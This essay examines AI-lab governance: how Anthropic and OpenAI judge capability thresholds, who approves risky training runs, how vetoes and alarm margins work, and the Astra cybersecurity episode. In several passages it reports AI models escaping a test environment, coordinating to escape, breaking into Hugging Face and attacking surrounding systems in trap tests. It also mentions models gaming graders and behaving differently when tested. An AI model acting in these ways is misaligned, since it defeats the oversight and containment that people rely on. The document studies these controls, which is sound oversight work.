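Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Two such years give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). To achieve that in one year while computing power still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three years' normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

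Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithmic progress would have to go perhaps two to three times as fast to reach the threshold. Researchers' labour would have to increase by more than that, because research also depends on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Cotra's final guess is around ten times, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. An employee feeling twice as productive is therefore weak evidence that the company has reached the threshold.

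OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is much higher than Anthropic's. One way to meet it is for a model to produce improvements as large as the one between two model generations in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. Its leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. A company progressing at twice its old speed could have met Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's.

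In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

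METR had access to the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. It calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. METR mainly objected that the public couldn't tell how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

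METR made its own estimate on the same day, 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided its models for free. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

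With an interval like that, the answer depends on the standard of proof. If the interval is read as a rough probability distribution, there is around a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. A company that waits for proof would find that it had not met the threshold, while one that acts once there is doubt would already have found, some time earlier, that it had.

The interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty. METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 with other analysis choices, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, read the same findings and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

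Readers can't settle the disagreement themselves. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. This is a real concern, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace might help a rival do the same. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but the public doesn't have the evidence it would need to reach its own.

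Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in a filing for its sale of shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. Eight days later, it based its declaration on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

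The day before, Anthropic had published a safety document judging, though with uncertainty, that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both findings can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research.

Acting on an expectation is sensible because by the time benchmarks show that research has sped up, the company may already have used the faster research to build another model. But expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. The filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR could not share forecasts for future models.

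Anthropic's motives are unclear. Declaring the threshold met brings extra obligations, which suggests the company was being candid. But companies selling shares also have legal reasons to disclose risks, and some investors may like to hear that research is going twice as fast.

The declaration's effect on outside review is also unclear. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. But the threshold is a rate of progress, which describes a company rather than any one model, so Anthropic could conclude that it has met the threshold but has no highly capable model. This gap may not matter in practice, because Anthropic's plans for this threshold include outside review of its risk reports anyway.

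Decisions about whether a capability threshold has been crossed will probably depend more on judgement in future. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure, based on METR's tests of public models.

### What did a High rating require?

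People can also agree on a classification and disagree about what follows from it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The company wrote that it did so as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but could not rule it out.

OpenAI's framework calls for security controls and protections against misuse by customers when a model is rated High in cybersecurity. It also calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. These are meant to stop the model from causing severe harm on its own initiative, for instance by having a second AI system monitor it or by limiting its access to other systems.

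The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of going ahead without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required. It argued that this also broke SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The critics read OpenAI's framework to mean that the High rating was enough to require the safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, though they measured it only indirectly.

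The critics' reading seems to fit the framework's wording better, while OpenAI's is a reasonable account of what the framework might have been meant to require. The column that lists the safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. Elsewhere, a table of possible responses to long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the cybersecurity entry, but in the column that describes the risk. OpenAI can argue that a safeguard has no purpose where the risk it addresses is absent, and that the framework calls these entries "guidelines".

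Whichever reading is right, OpenAI wrote the rule, classified the model, and then interpreted the rule after the release. If it had published its interpretation beforehand, critics could have called it too lax, but they would have had much less reason to accuse the company of breaking its word.

The dispute also shows that a company can apply different standards of evidence to different abilities. OpenAI assumed that the model might be High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule this out, but for long-range autonomy it relied on the lack of positive evidence. If a safeguard depends on two conditions, a company that is cautious about only one of them can still end up without it.

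### How nuclear plants classify their own changes

For decades, operators of American nuclear plants have decided for themselves which changes need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets them alter a plant or its procedures, or run a new test, without asking the NRC first, as long as the change stays within certain limits.

Engineers first screen the proposal to see whether it affects the plant as described in its safety analysis report, the document that sets out how the plant would cope with accidents. If it does, they compare it with eight criteria. The operator needs the NRC's approval in advance if the change would do any of the following:

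- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, in the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions, or in the consequences of either (four criteria)
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new kind of result (two criteria)
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from the methods of calculation on which the safety analysis relies

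The operator also needs approval for any change to the technical specifications in its licence.

If the engineers conclude that they don't need approval under these criteria, they have to write down why. The operator must keep the records and send the NRC a summary of its evaluations at least every two years. NRC inspectors sample the evaluations and the changes that the operator screened out at the first step. They can cite the operator for a violation if they find that it should have asked for approval.

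Before 1999, the NRC rule required an operator to get approval for any change that might increase the probability or consequences of an accident. Read strictly, this covered trivial changes, because an engineer can rarely prove that a change has no effect. The NRC then raised the threshold to "more than a minimal increase". An AI company that acts on doubt may need a similar lower limit, so that it has to rule out only a meaningful increase in danger.

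Minimal increases can add up, as small gains in capability do. Under industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, an increase in estimated radiation dose counts as minimal, roughly, if it uses up no more than a tenth of the gap between the current estimate and the regulatory limit. No series of such changes can reach the limit, because each leaves at least 90% of the remaining gap. But seven of them could use up just over half of the original gap (1 − 0.9⁷ is about 52%) without anyone asking the NRC for approval.

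Letting a company classify its own changes can also fail when a regulator inspects its reasoning. Southern California Edison installed new steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011, after concluding that most of the redesign did not need advance approval. In January 2012 a tube in one of them leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many others. The company closed the plant permanently in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had missed opportunities to question the company's reasoning during a 2009 inspection. A full review might also have missed the design fault, but the company's conclusion made such a review much less likely.

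AI developers have a harder task than plant operators. An operator compares a planned change with a safety analysis the regulator has already examined, and can usually calculate the effect before making the change. An AI company has no such baseline and may have to make the change to learn its effect. It can still copy the practice of recording the reasons for each finding that a threshold has not been crossed, and letting outsiders check a sample of those findings. Otherwise, outside reviewers will mostly see models the company already considers dangerous, and few of those it may have wrongly cleared.

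The criterion about methods of calculation would also be useful. It stops a plant operator from switching to a more forgiving calculation and then reporting that the risk is small. An AI company can replace an old test with a new one, often for good reasons, and then use the new test to find that a model is below the threshold. If the company had to get outside approval for the new test first, or at least run both tests on the same model and publish both results, readers could tell whether the model or the test had changed.

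## Who signs inside the company

After a developer classifies a model, or when it wants to start a run whose result it can't classify yet, somebody has to approve the next step. At the leading companies, this is usually one executive or a small group of them. The policies differ in whether the approver changes as the danger grows and in how many people can refuse approval.

### One decision-maker at OpenAI

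Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a delegate, who decides. According to OpenAI, these decisions include whether to deploy a model and whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework.

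For a model above a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stricter conditions. Its members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew. If the members disagree, the chair decides for the group.

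SAG can't delay a release, but it decides which models the framework covers and approves the threat models, which describe how an AI system could lead to severe harm. Approving the threat models matters because staff are unlikely to test for a danger that none of them includes.

The approver stays the same at every level of risk. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The framework called for stronger safeguards but left the decision to the same person who decides on High models. This avoids the circularity described earlier. The drawback is that the most dangerous models don't get a more independent approver.

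OpenAI's framework sets no minimum rank for the chief executive's delegate and doesn't reserve decisions on Critical models for the chief executive, so a Critical model might even be approved by someone more junior than the person who approves a High one. The company's security rules for High models call for more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure. On paper, a change to an important server can therefore need more approvals than the release of the model running on it.

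OpenAI's compliance document for California and the European Union, the Frontier Governance Framework, adds little about who decides. OpenAI wrote that a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but did not name the approver. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment decisions, but it gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of these risks for EU purposes.

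In practice, people well below the chief executive make many decisions. Not For Private Gain points out that in the 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, employees decided how to test a model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it, and what to do on discovering that models were coordinating to escape. The framework's approval rules mainly cover deployments, so they offered little guidance on who should make such choices.

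SAG also depends on other staff for its evidence, and OpenAI reorganised those staff in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

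Specialists who work beside the engineers may understand a model better, and warnings can be filed and forgotten in a central team. But specialists inside a product team may share its deadlines. Jain and SAG now seem to be responsible for adding up the risks from the different fields.

### Two signatures at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide together, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can only advise. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the RSO also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy and makes sure there are enough resources to carry it out.

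The policy seems to require both signatories to agree, which would give the officer a veto. But its governance section doesn't say what happens if they disagree, or who appoints or dismisses the officer, so it is unclear how strong that veto is. It would be much weaker if the chief executive could replace an officer who refused to sign.

Anthropic gives more protection to staff who report that someone has broken the policy. They can report anonymously, and they can also go to an executive who doesn't answer to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member, but no matching rule covers complaints about the chief executive. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports, substantiated or not. These protections help an employee who thinks the company skipped a required step more than one who thinks it followed every step and still made a bad decision.

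Crossing a capability threshold does not by itself change who must give approval at Anthropic. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve a report only when the company relies heavily on marginal risk analysis. This trigger is not circular, because a company knows when it is making that argument, but the earlier worry about who interprets the trigger remains.

The schedule also limits what the two signatures cover. Anthropic doesn't publish a risk report with every model, so it takes many steps between reports. The RSO is supposed to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions, but the policy lets the company judge which ones are relevant.

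### Councils and unnamed executives

Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangerous abilities, with alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches them. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff write a response plan for a corporate governance body to approve. The framework lists three examples of such bodies: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. Before general release, such a body must also accept a safety case for each critical level the model has reached.

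Here the approver does change with the outcome, because a council must approve the plan only after a model sets off an alert. The early alert leaves some margin for error, as does sending a run to the board when its forecast is still well below the threshold. But the framework did not specify which council handles which case, how its members vote or whether a more senior executive can overrule them. Executives also lead the councils. In 2025, co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, and the company's chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

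Meta and Microsoft published their policies in February 2025, and xAI published a full version of its own that August.

| Company, 2025 policy | Who prepares the case | Who decides | Does the approver change with risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Internal and external researchers | "Senior-level decision-makers", without names or titles | Not clearly. The required action changes: no release at "high" risk, no further development at "critical" |
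| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and recommend how to deploy it | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Yes. High and critical risks need further review |
| xAI | Staff who "own" particular risks | No final approver named | No rule for this |

Microsoft's policy comes closest to setting out successive levels of approval, but it has few levels, and the people at the top can delegate, as they can at OpenAI. Meta's policy is clear about the consequences of each level of risk but vague about who decides. An outsider trying to find out who approved a bad release would have somewhere to start at Microsoft, but much less to go on at Meta or xAI.

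### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In late September 2026, OpenAI proposed a different design for frontier reinforcement learning (RL) runs, in which several people can refuse a run. According to the Chinese journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the training team writes a safety case covering three kinds of protection before starting or continuing such a run.

For training, the team checks the data and graders, and uses AI agents to find and repair faulty practice tasks, so that the model doesn't learn to get high scores by cheating. It also tracks whether the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. For containment, engineers harden the sandbox in which the model runs and the systems around it, and testers keep trying to break them. The team must keep tamper-proof records of what the model did. Live monitoring should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour,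 and the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

This kind of safety case depends less on forecasting the model's abilities than a capability threshold does. The team argues that the run will be acceptably safe even if the model is stronger than expected. That argument can hold only up to a point, because a stronger model is better at escaping from a sandbox.

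When the safety case is ready, someone other than its author looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report with their own estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond to the report. The choice of dissenter matters a lot, because a colleague from the same team knows where the weak points are but may want the run to go ahead, while someone from another team may be freer to object but miss a technical flaw.

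The safety case then goes to several senior leaders, such as the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee should have access to the safety case, and auditors should have enough access to check its claims. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company should start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

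According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the guidelines also make the senior managers in charge of a run responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect this. The report names the head of research and research vice-presidents, who are also on the list of reviewers. Unless OpenAI has each run reviewed by a research leader who isn't in charge of it, the person who wants the run to happen will hold one of the vetoes.

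Performance reviews can give these managers a reason to take the safety case seriously. But serious incidents are rare, so results alone are a poor guide to how careful a manager was. If careless work leads to a serious incident in 2% of years, a careless manager will still avoid one in 49 years out of 50, and will probably have finished more runs than a careful colleague. A review that penalises incidents also gives managers a reason to describe them as minor. OpenAI would do better to assess the quality of the safety case, using the dissenting report, before anyone knows how the run turned out.

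Under this design, the same reviewers handle every frontier RL run, whatever the run is expected to produce. The approver depends on the type of run, which the company knows beforehand, so the rule isn't circular. Somebody still has to decide which runs count as "frontier".

### How much of this is in force?

OpenAI's September guidelines described what ought to happen, with full safety cases as an aspiration. The company said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices, but was already putting the recommendations into effect internally and expected to keep changing them over the following weeks. By November, according to its account of managing risk from training to deployment, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use.

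OpenAI has partly put safety cases into practice, but it is less clear whether the vetoes are binding. The 2025 framework gives leadership all final decisions, and the chief executive isn't among the reviewers named in the news reports. The guidelines suggest that a run stops if the head of safety vetoes it, even if the chief executive wants it to go ahead. But the framework suggests that the chief executive would decide, which would make the veto only strong advice.

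The law probably doesn't settle this either. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53, and that framework refers back to the 2025 rules. OpenAI could make the vetoes much firmer by writing them into either document and stating who, if anyone, can override a veto.

### What several vetoes can catch

Suppose three leaders review a run they should refuse, and each has a 60% chance of noticing the problem. The run gets through only if all three miss it, which happens 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time if their mistakes are independent. A single reviewer would miss it 40% of the time.

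But the three leaders will probably all read the same safety case. Suppose it misleads all of them 20% of the time, perhaps because a test was faulty, and they judge independently the rest of the time. The share of bad runs that gets through is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.064, or about 25%, almost four times the 6.4% that would get through if they always judged independently.

Part of this increase comes from the misleading report making each reviewer less accurate overall. If each reviewer's chance of spotting a problem in an honest report rose to 75%, their overall accuracy would be back at 60%. About 21% of bad runs would still get through (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³), so most of the increase comes from the reviewers making the same mistake at the same time.

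Vetoes also stop runs that should go ahead. If each of the three reviewers wrongly blocks 5% of sound runs, together they block about 14% (1 − 0.95³). The table compares these results with those of some other arrangements, all invented.

| Arrangement | Bad runs that get through | Sound runs that reviewers block |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, no misleading report | 40% | 5% |
| Three independent reviewers, each with a veto | 6.4% | 14% |
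| Three independent reviewers, majority vote | 35% | 0.7% |
| Three vetoes, shared report that misleads 20% of the time | 25% | 14% |
| Four vetoes, same shared report | 22% | 19% |
| Three vetoes, same report, and a dissenter who exposes half of the misleading cases | 16% | 14% |

A competent dissenter does more good than a fourth veto and blocks fewer sound runs. Even with a hundred reviewers, at least 20% of bad runs would get through, because the reports on those runs would mislead every reviewer. If the dissenter exposes half of the misleading reports, that minimum falls to 10%. This assumes that the dissenter raises no false alarms, which would also block some sound runs, and can look at the raw evidence. Someone who reads only the safety case may be misled like everyone else.

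Whether the extra vetoes are worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Imagine 1,000 proposed runs, 100 of them bad, all judged from the shared report. One reviewer would let through 52 of the bad runs and block 45 of the sound ones. Three reviewers, each with a veto, would let through about 25 bad runs and block about 128 sound ones. The company would stop 27 more bad runs but block 83 more sound ones, which is worthwhile if a bad run does more than about three times as much harm as wrongly blocking a sound one. Runs that could lead to a catastrophe easily meet that condition, particularly since a block usually means a delay while the team improves its case.

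If a team can submit the same bad run three times, and three independent reviewers judge it afresh each time, the chance that they approve it at least once rises from 6.4% to about 18%. After a veto, a team should therefore have to show what it has changed, and the reviewers should see the earlier objections.

### One accountable executive or several vetoes?

The argument for a single decision-maker is mostly about responsibility. If the chief executive approves a run and it goes wrong, everybody knows whom to blame. When three people share the decision, each may assume that the other two have read the safety case properly. If this lowers each reviewer's chance of catching a bad run from 60% to 30%, three independent reviewers let through 34% of bad runs (0.7³), hardly better than the 40% that one careful reviewer lets through. One person can also decide faster and weigh the risk of a run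 against the benefits. Someone who can only refuse may think too little about what the company loses by refusing, or may use the veto to win an unrelated argument.

The argument for several vetoes is that advice is easy to ignore. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives about the problem months before the company's models broke out of testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues. The employees had no power to stop the tests, so the executives could disregard their warning.

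*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* proposes requiring four groups to approve a risky deployment or further development past a checkpoint. Each group would also have an emergency stop button. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had advised against launching in such cold weather but had no authority to stop the launch.

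Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, did take part in the final decision, which complicates the case. He at first supported the engineers. After NASA managers objected to the delay and another Thiokol executive told him to put on his "management hat", he joined the other managers in recommending the launch. Giving a veto to the engineers who never changed their minds might have saved the crew. Lund might not have used one, because he was under pressure from his superiors and the company's biggest customer.

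The reviewers in OpenAI's September design are closer to Lund's position than to the engineers'. A head of safety or chief scientist generally depends on the chief executive for promotion, budget and perhaps their job. Many executives also own shares in the company and lose money if a delay hurts it. They may sincerely believe that a run is safe enough but still have been easier to persuade than an outsider. Three such people are not independent in the way the calculation requires, even if each reads different evidence.

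The dissenting report depends on less senior staff feeling able to criticise a run that their bosses want. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed told SAG and the board's safety committee that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). One of them, Wang, had co-led the company's safety-case programme. They say they acted within the norms of the time, and they do not claim that OpenAI dismissed them for opposing a training run. OpenAI defended the decision, alleging a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Whoever is right about the dismissals, a potential dissenter who can't tell where the limits are has a reason to write a milder report.

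A company can have both one responsible person and several vetoes. The chief executive could remain answerable for every approval, while the head of safety and the dissenter could each stop a run until the board had reviewed it. They would be freer to use that power if no one but the board could dismiss them or cut their pay. They should give written reasons for approvals as well as refusals, so that the board can later see whether they had read the evidence or simply followed the others. The drawback is that the board would have to settle some disputes quickly, possibly while an expensive run stood idle.

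## When a threshold is crossed during training

A release can wait for approval, but a training run keeps changing the model while people decide what to do. If tests during a run show that the model is above a capability threshold, the company can no longer get approval before the increase, as it should have. The model already exists, so somebody could steal it even if the company stopped training that day, and the company has already spent much of the money for the run.

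The right decision can also depend on when the board learns the facts. Suppose a run costs 100 units, the finished model would be worth 150, and the expected harm from it is 60. A board that knew this in advance would refuse the run, because it would lose 10 overall. If the board learns the same facts after the company has spent 80, finishing costs only 20 more and brings a net gain of 70 (150 − 20 − 60). The board would then be right to approve a run that it would have been right to refuse at the start, even if no member was reluctant to admit that money had been wasted.

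Stopping late may also prevent less harm. If 20 of the 60 units of harm come from the risk that someone steals the copy the company already has, stopping the run averts only 40 unless the board also has the weights deleted. A research team that starts a run without senior approval therefore has a good chance of being allowed to finish it. To avoid this, the company has to involve the senior approver before the model reaches the threshold.

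### How far below the threshold should the alarm be?

A company can set an alarm at a lower score and require senior approval to continue once the model reaches it. The gap between the alarm and the threshold has to cover the model's improvement between tests, its further improvement while staff read the results, and any error in the tests:

*margin* = *growth per week* × (*weeks between tests* + *weeks of delay*) + *measurement error*

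Suppose the threshold is 100 points and the model gains 2 points a week. The company tests it every 2 weeks, takes 1 week to read the results, and may understate the model's ability by up to 3 points. The margin is 2 × (2 + 1) + 3 = 9 points, so the company should set the alarm at 91.

To see why, imagine that the model scores 90.9, just too low to set off the alarm, when its true level is 93.9. The next test is two weeks later, and staff read the result a week after that. By then the model has gained 6 points and is at 99.9, just below the threshold. If the company had set the alarm at 95, the model could have scored 94.9 with a true level of 97.9, and reached 103.9 before anyone knew it had passed the alarm.

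The company can use a smaller margin if it tests more often or stops training while it waits for results. It needs a larger one to keep training after the alarm while it prepares safeguards.

| Arrangement | Margin | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 9 | 91 |
| Test every week | 7 | 93 |
| Stop training while staff read the results | 7 | 93 |
| Keep training for 4 weeks after the alarm | 17 | 83 |
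| The model gains 4 points a week | 15 | 85 |

The growth rate is the hardest of these numbers to know, because the company has to estimate it from earlier runs or from earlier in the same run. If the company expects 2 points a week and the model gains 4, the model could reach 105.9 even with an alarm set at 91. A mistake of this size is plausible, since METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become almost twice as fast within about a year. Using the fastest plausible growth rate would be safer than using the average.

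Capability may also grow in jumps. A model can gain ten points in an afternoon if someone gives it a better tool, and fortnightly tests would not catch this in time. The company would have to test the model with the tool in a closed environment before allowing wider use.

If 3 points is the standard deviation of the error rather than its maximum, the model's true level will be more than 3 points above its score about 16% of the time. To cover all but 5% of cases, the company has to allow 4.9 points, which raises the margin to about 11. These figures assume that the errors are normally distributed around zero. But if the testers don't try hard enough, every score will be too low, and repeating the test won't help.

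An early alarm will lead senior people to review some runs unnecessarily. If a model gains 2 points a week, an alarm at 91 goes off four and a half weeks before the model reaches the threshold of 100, and some runs will end at 95 without ever crossing it. This seems acceptable if the alarm only starts a review, but false alarms would be much more disruptive if they always stopped the run.

Anthropic promised such a margin in its first policy, as a sixfold buffer in effective compute. In 2024 it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that buffer. The parts of such a margin multiply, so if a company tests after every fourfold increase, as Anthropic's later policy provided, a sixfold buffer leaves a factor of only 1.5 for delay and error together. The company also has to show that a model that passes the test would still be below the threshold with six times the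 compute. Without that evidence, the real buffer might be much smaller than sixfold, or might not exist.

### Astra, by date

OpenAI's lower threshold for cybersecurity, High, might have given warning of Critical. But OpenAI had treated models as High since February 2026, so by August that classification could no longer show that Critical was close. OpenAI had given earlier notice in biology. As it recalled in its August announcement, it set out its planned safeguards in June 2025, while its models were still approaching High. The public got no such notice about Astra before hearing that the model might already be Critical.

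| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded, after several days of tests, that it couldn't rule out a Critical ability |
| 7 August | Told the public, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for deployment, and said its largest planned RL run was still on hold |
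| 28 August | Restarted the large RL run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra to a limited set of organisations |

Much of the work on Astra continued after 7 August, when OpenAI paused only the activities that did not meet its new controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for RL training and evaluations. By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements and was continuing, while OpenAI described "a significant number of workloads" as still paused. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

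There is a good argument for a partial halt. OpenAI needed to run Astra to find out whether it was Critical, and the people trying to make it safer needed access to it. A complete halt would have stopped both kinds of work. Under a partial halt, however, the company has to decide which work reduces the danger and which adds to it, and a single training run can do both.

The dates suggest that the finding about Astra didn't cause the two-week pause, although the two are often linked. If the two weeks were already over when OpenAI announced them on 18 August, the pause must have begun by 4 August, at least two days before the finding. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the first halt to July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused the training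 "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its training systems.

OpenAI had given a slightly different impression in August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company calling its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns. The break-in and the crossing of the capability threshold probably both contributed to the changes. But if the dates are right, OpenAI stopped training because of the break-in, then tightened the conditions for restarting because of the threshold.

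The halt rule in OpenAI's 2025 framework may never have applied when it would have made a difference. The halt begins when a model "reaches" Critical and lasts until OpenAI has specified the necessary safeguards, which it had not done when it wrote the framework. From 6 August, Astra was only possibly Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. By the time OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical, it had restarted its largest run and judged the safeguards good enough.

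This order of events could be entirely proper. OpenAI acted in August, before it had proof, and used the time to build the safeguards. The process would be less reassuring if a company could keep a model at "cannot rule out" for as long as a formal finding would be inconvenient. A deadline would help. If the company couldn't clear a model within, say, two weeks, the model would count as having crossed the threshold.

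### What was the evidence?

OpenAI published several kinds of evidence that Astra was Critical. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score is weak evidence of how capable a model is, because a much stronger model would get the same score. Astra might also have seen some of the answers in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

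Human experts also directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks. The framework's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and these examples cover only a few. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it could safely publish, or it may have generalised from a small number of impressive results. Either way, it erred on the side of caution, so outsiders have had little reason to complain about the finding.

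Evidence about safeguards matters more for the decisions to restart and release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get around its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Other safeguards, such as systems that screen users' conversations, would have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

OpenAI also set traps to test whether the models would attack the systems around them instead of doing a very hard task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but even with no attempts in 100 tests, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. A model that recognised the trap might also behave better in the test than elsewhere.

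Another problem with using these results to justify the restart of 28 August is that the people who approved it were again approving a model that didn't exist yet. OpenAI had held back its larger RL runs for "future versions of Astra". Evidence that the current Astra behaves well is relevant to how those versions will behave, but more RL training can change both a model's abilities and its behaviour.

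### Who made the decisions?

In its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI did not name anyone who made these decisions. It wrote that "we" had concluded, paused, restarted and designated. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) should have given advice and OpenAI's leadership should have made the decisions, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee.

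An outsider can therefore work out who was supposed to decide, but can't tell from the announcements who did, whether SAG met on the night of 6 August, or whether anyone disagreed. The announcements also leave out who approved the training that made Astra so capable, and what forecast that person had seen. The most important gap concerns the restart. OpenAI wrote that it had set "higher bars" for safety and security, but didn't say who judged that the run had cleared them.

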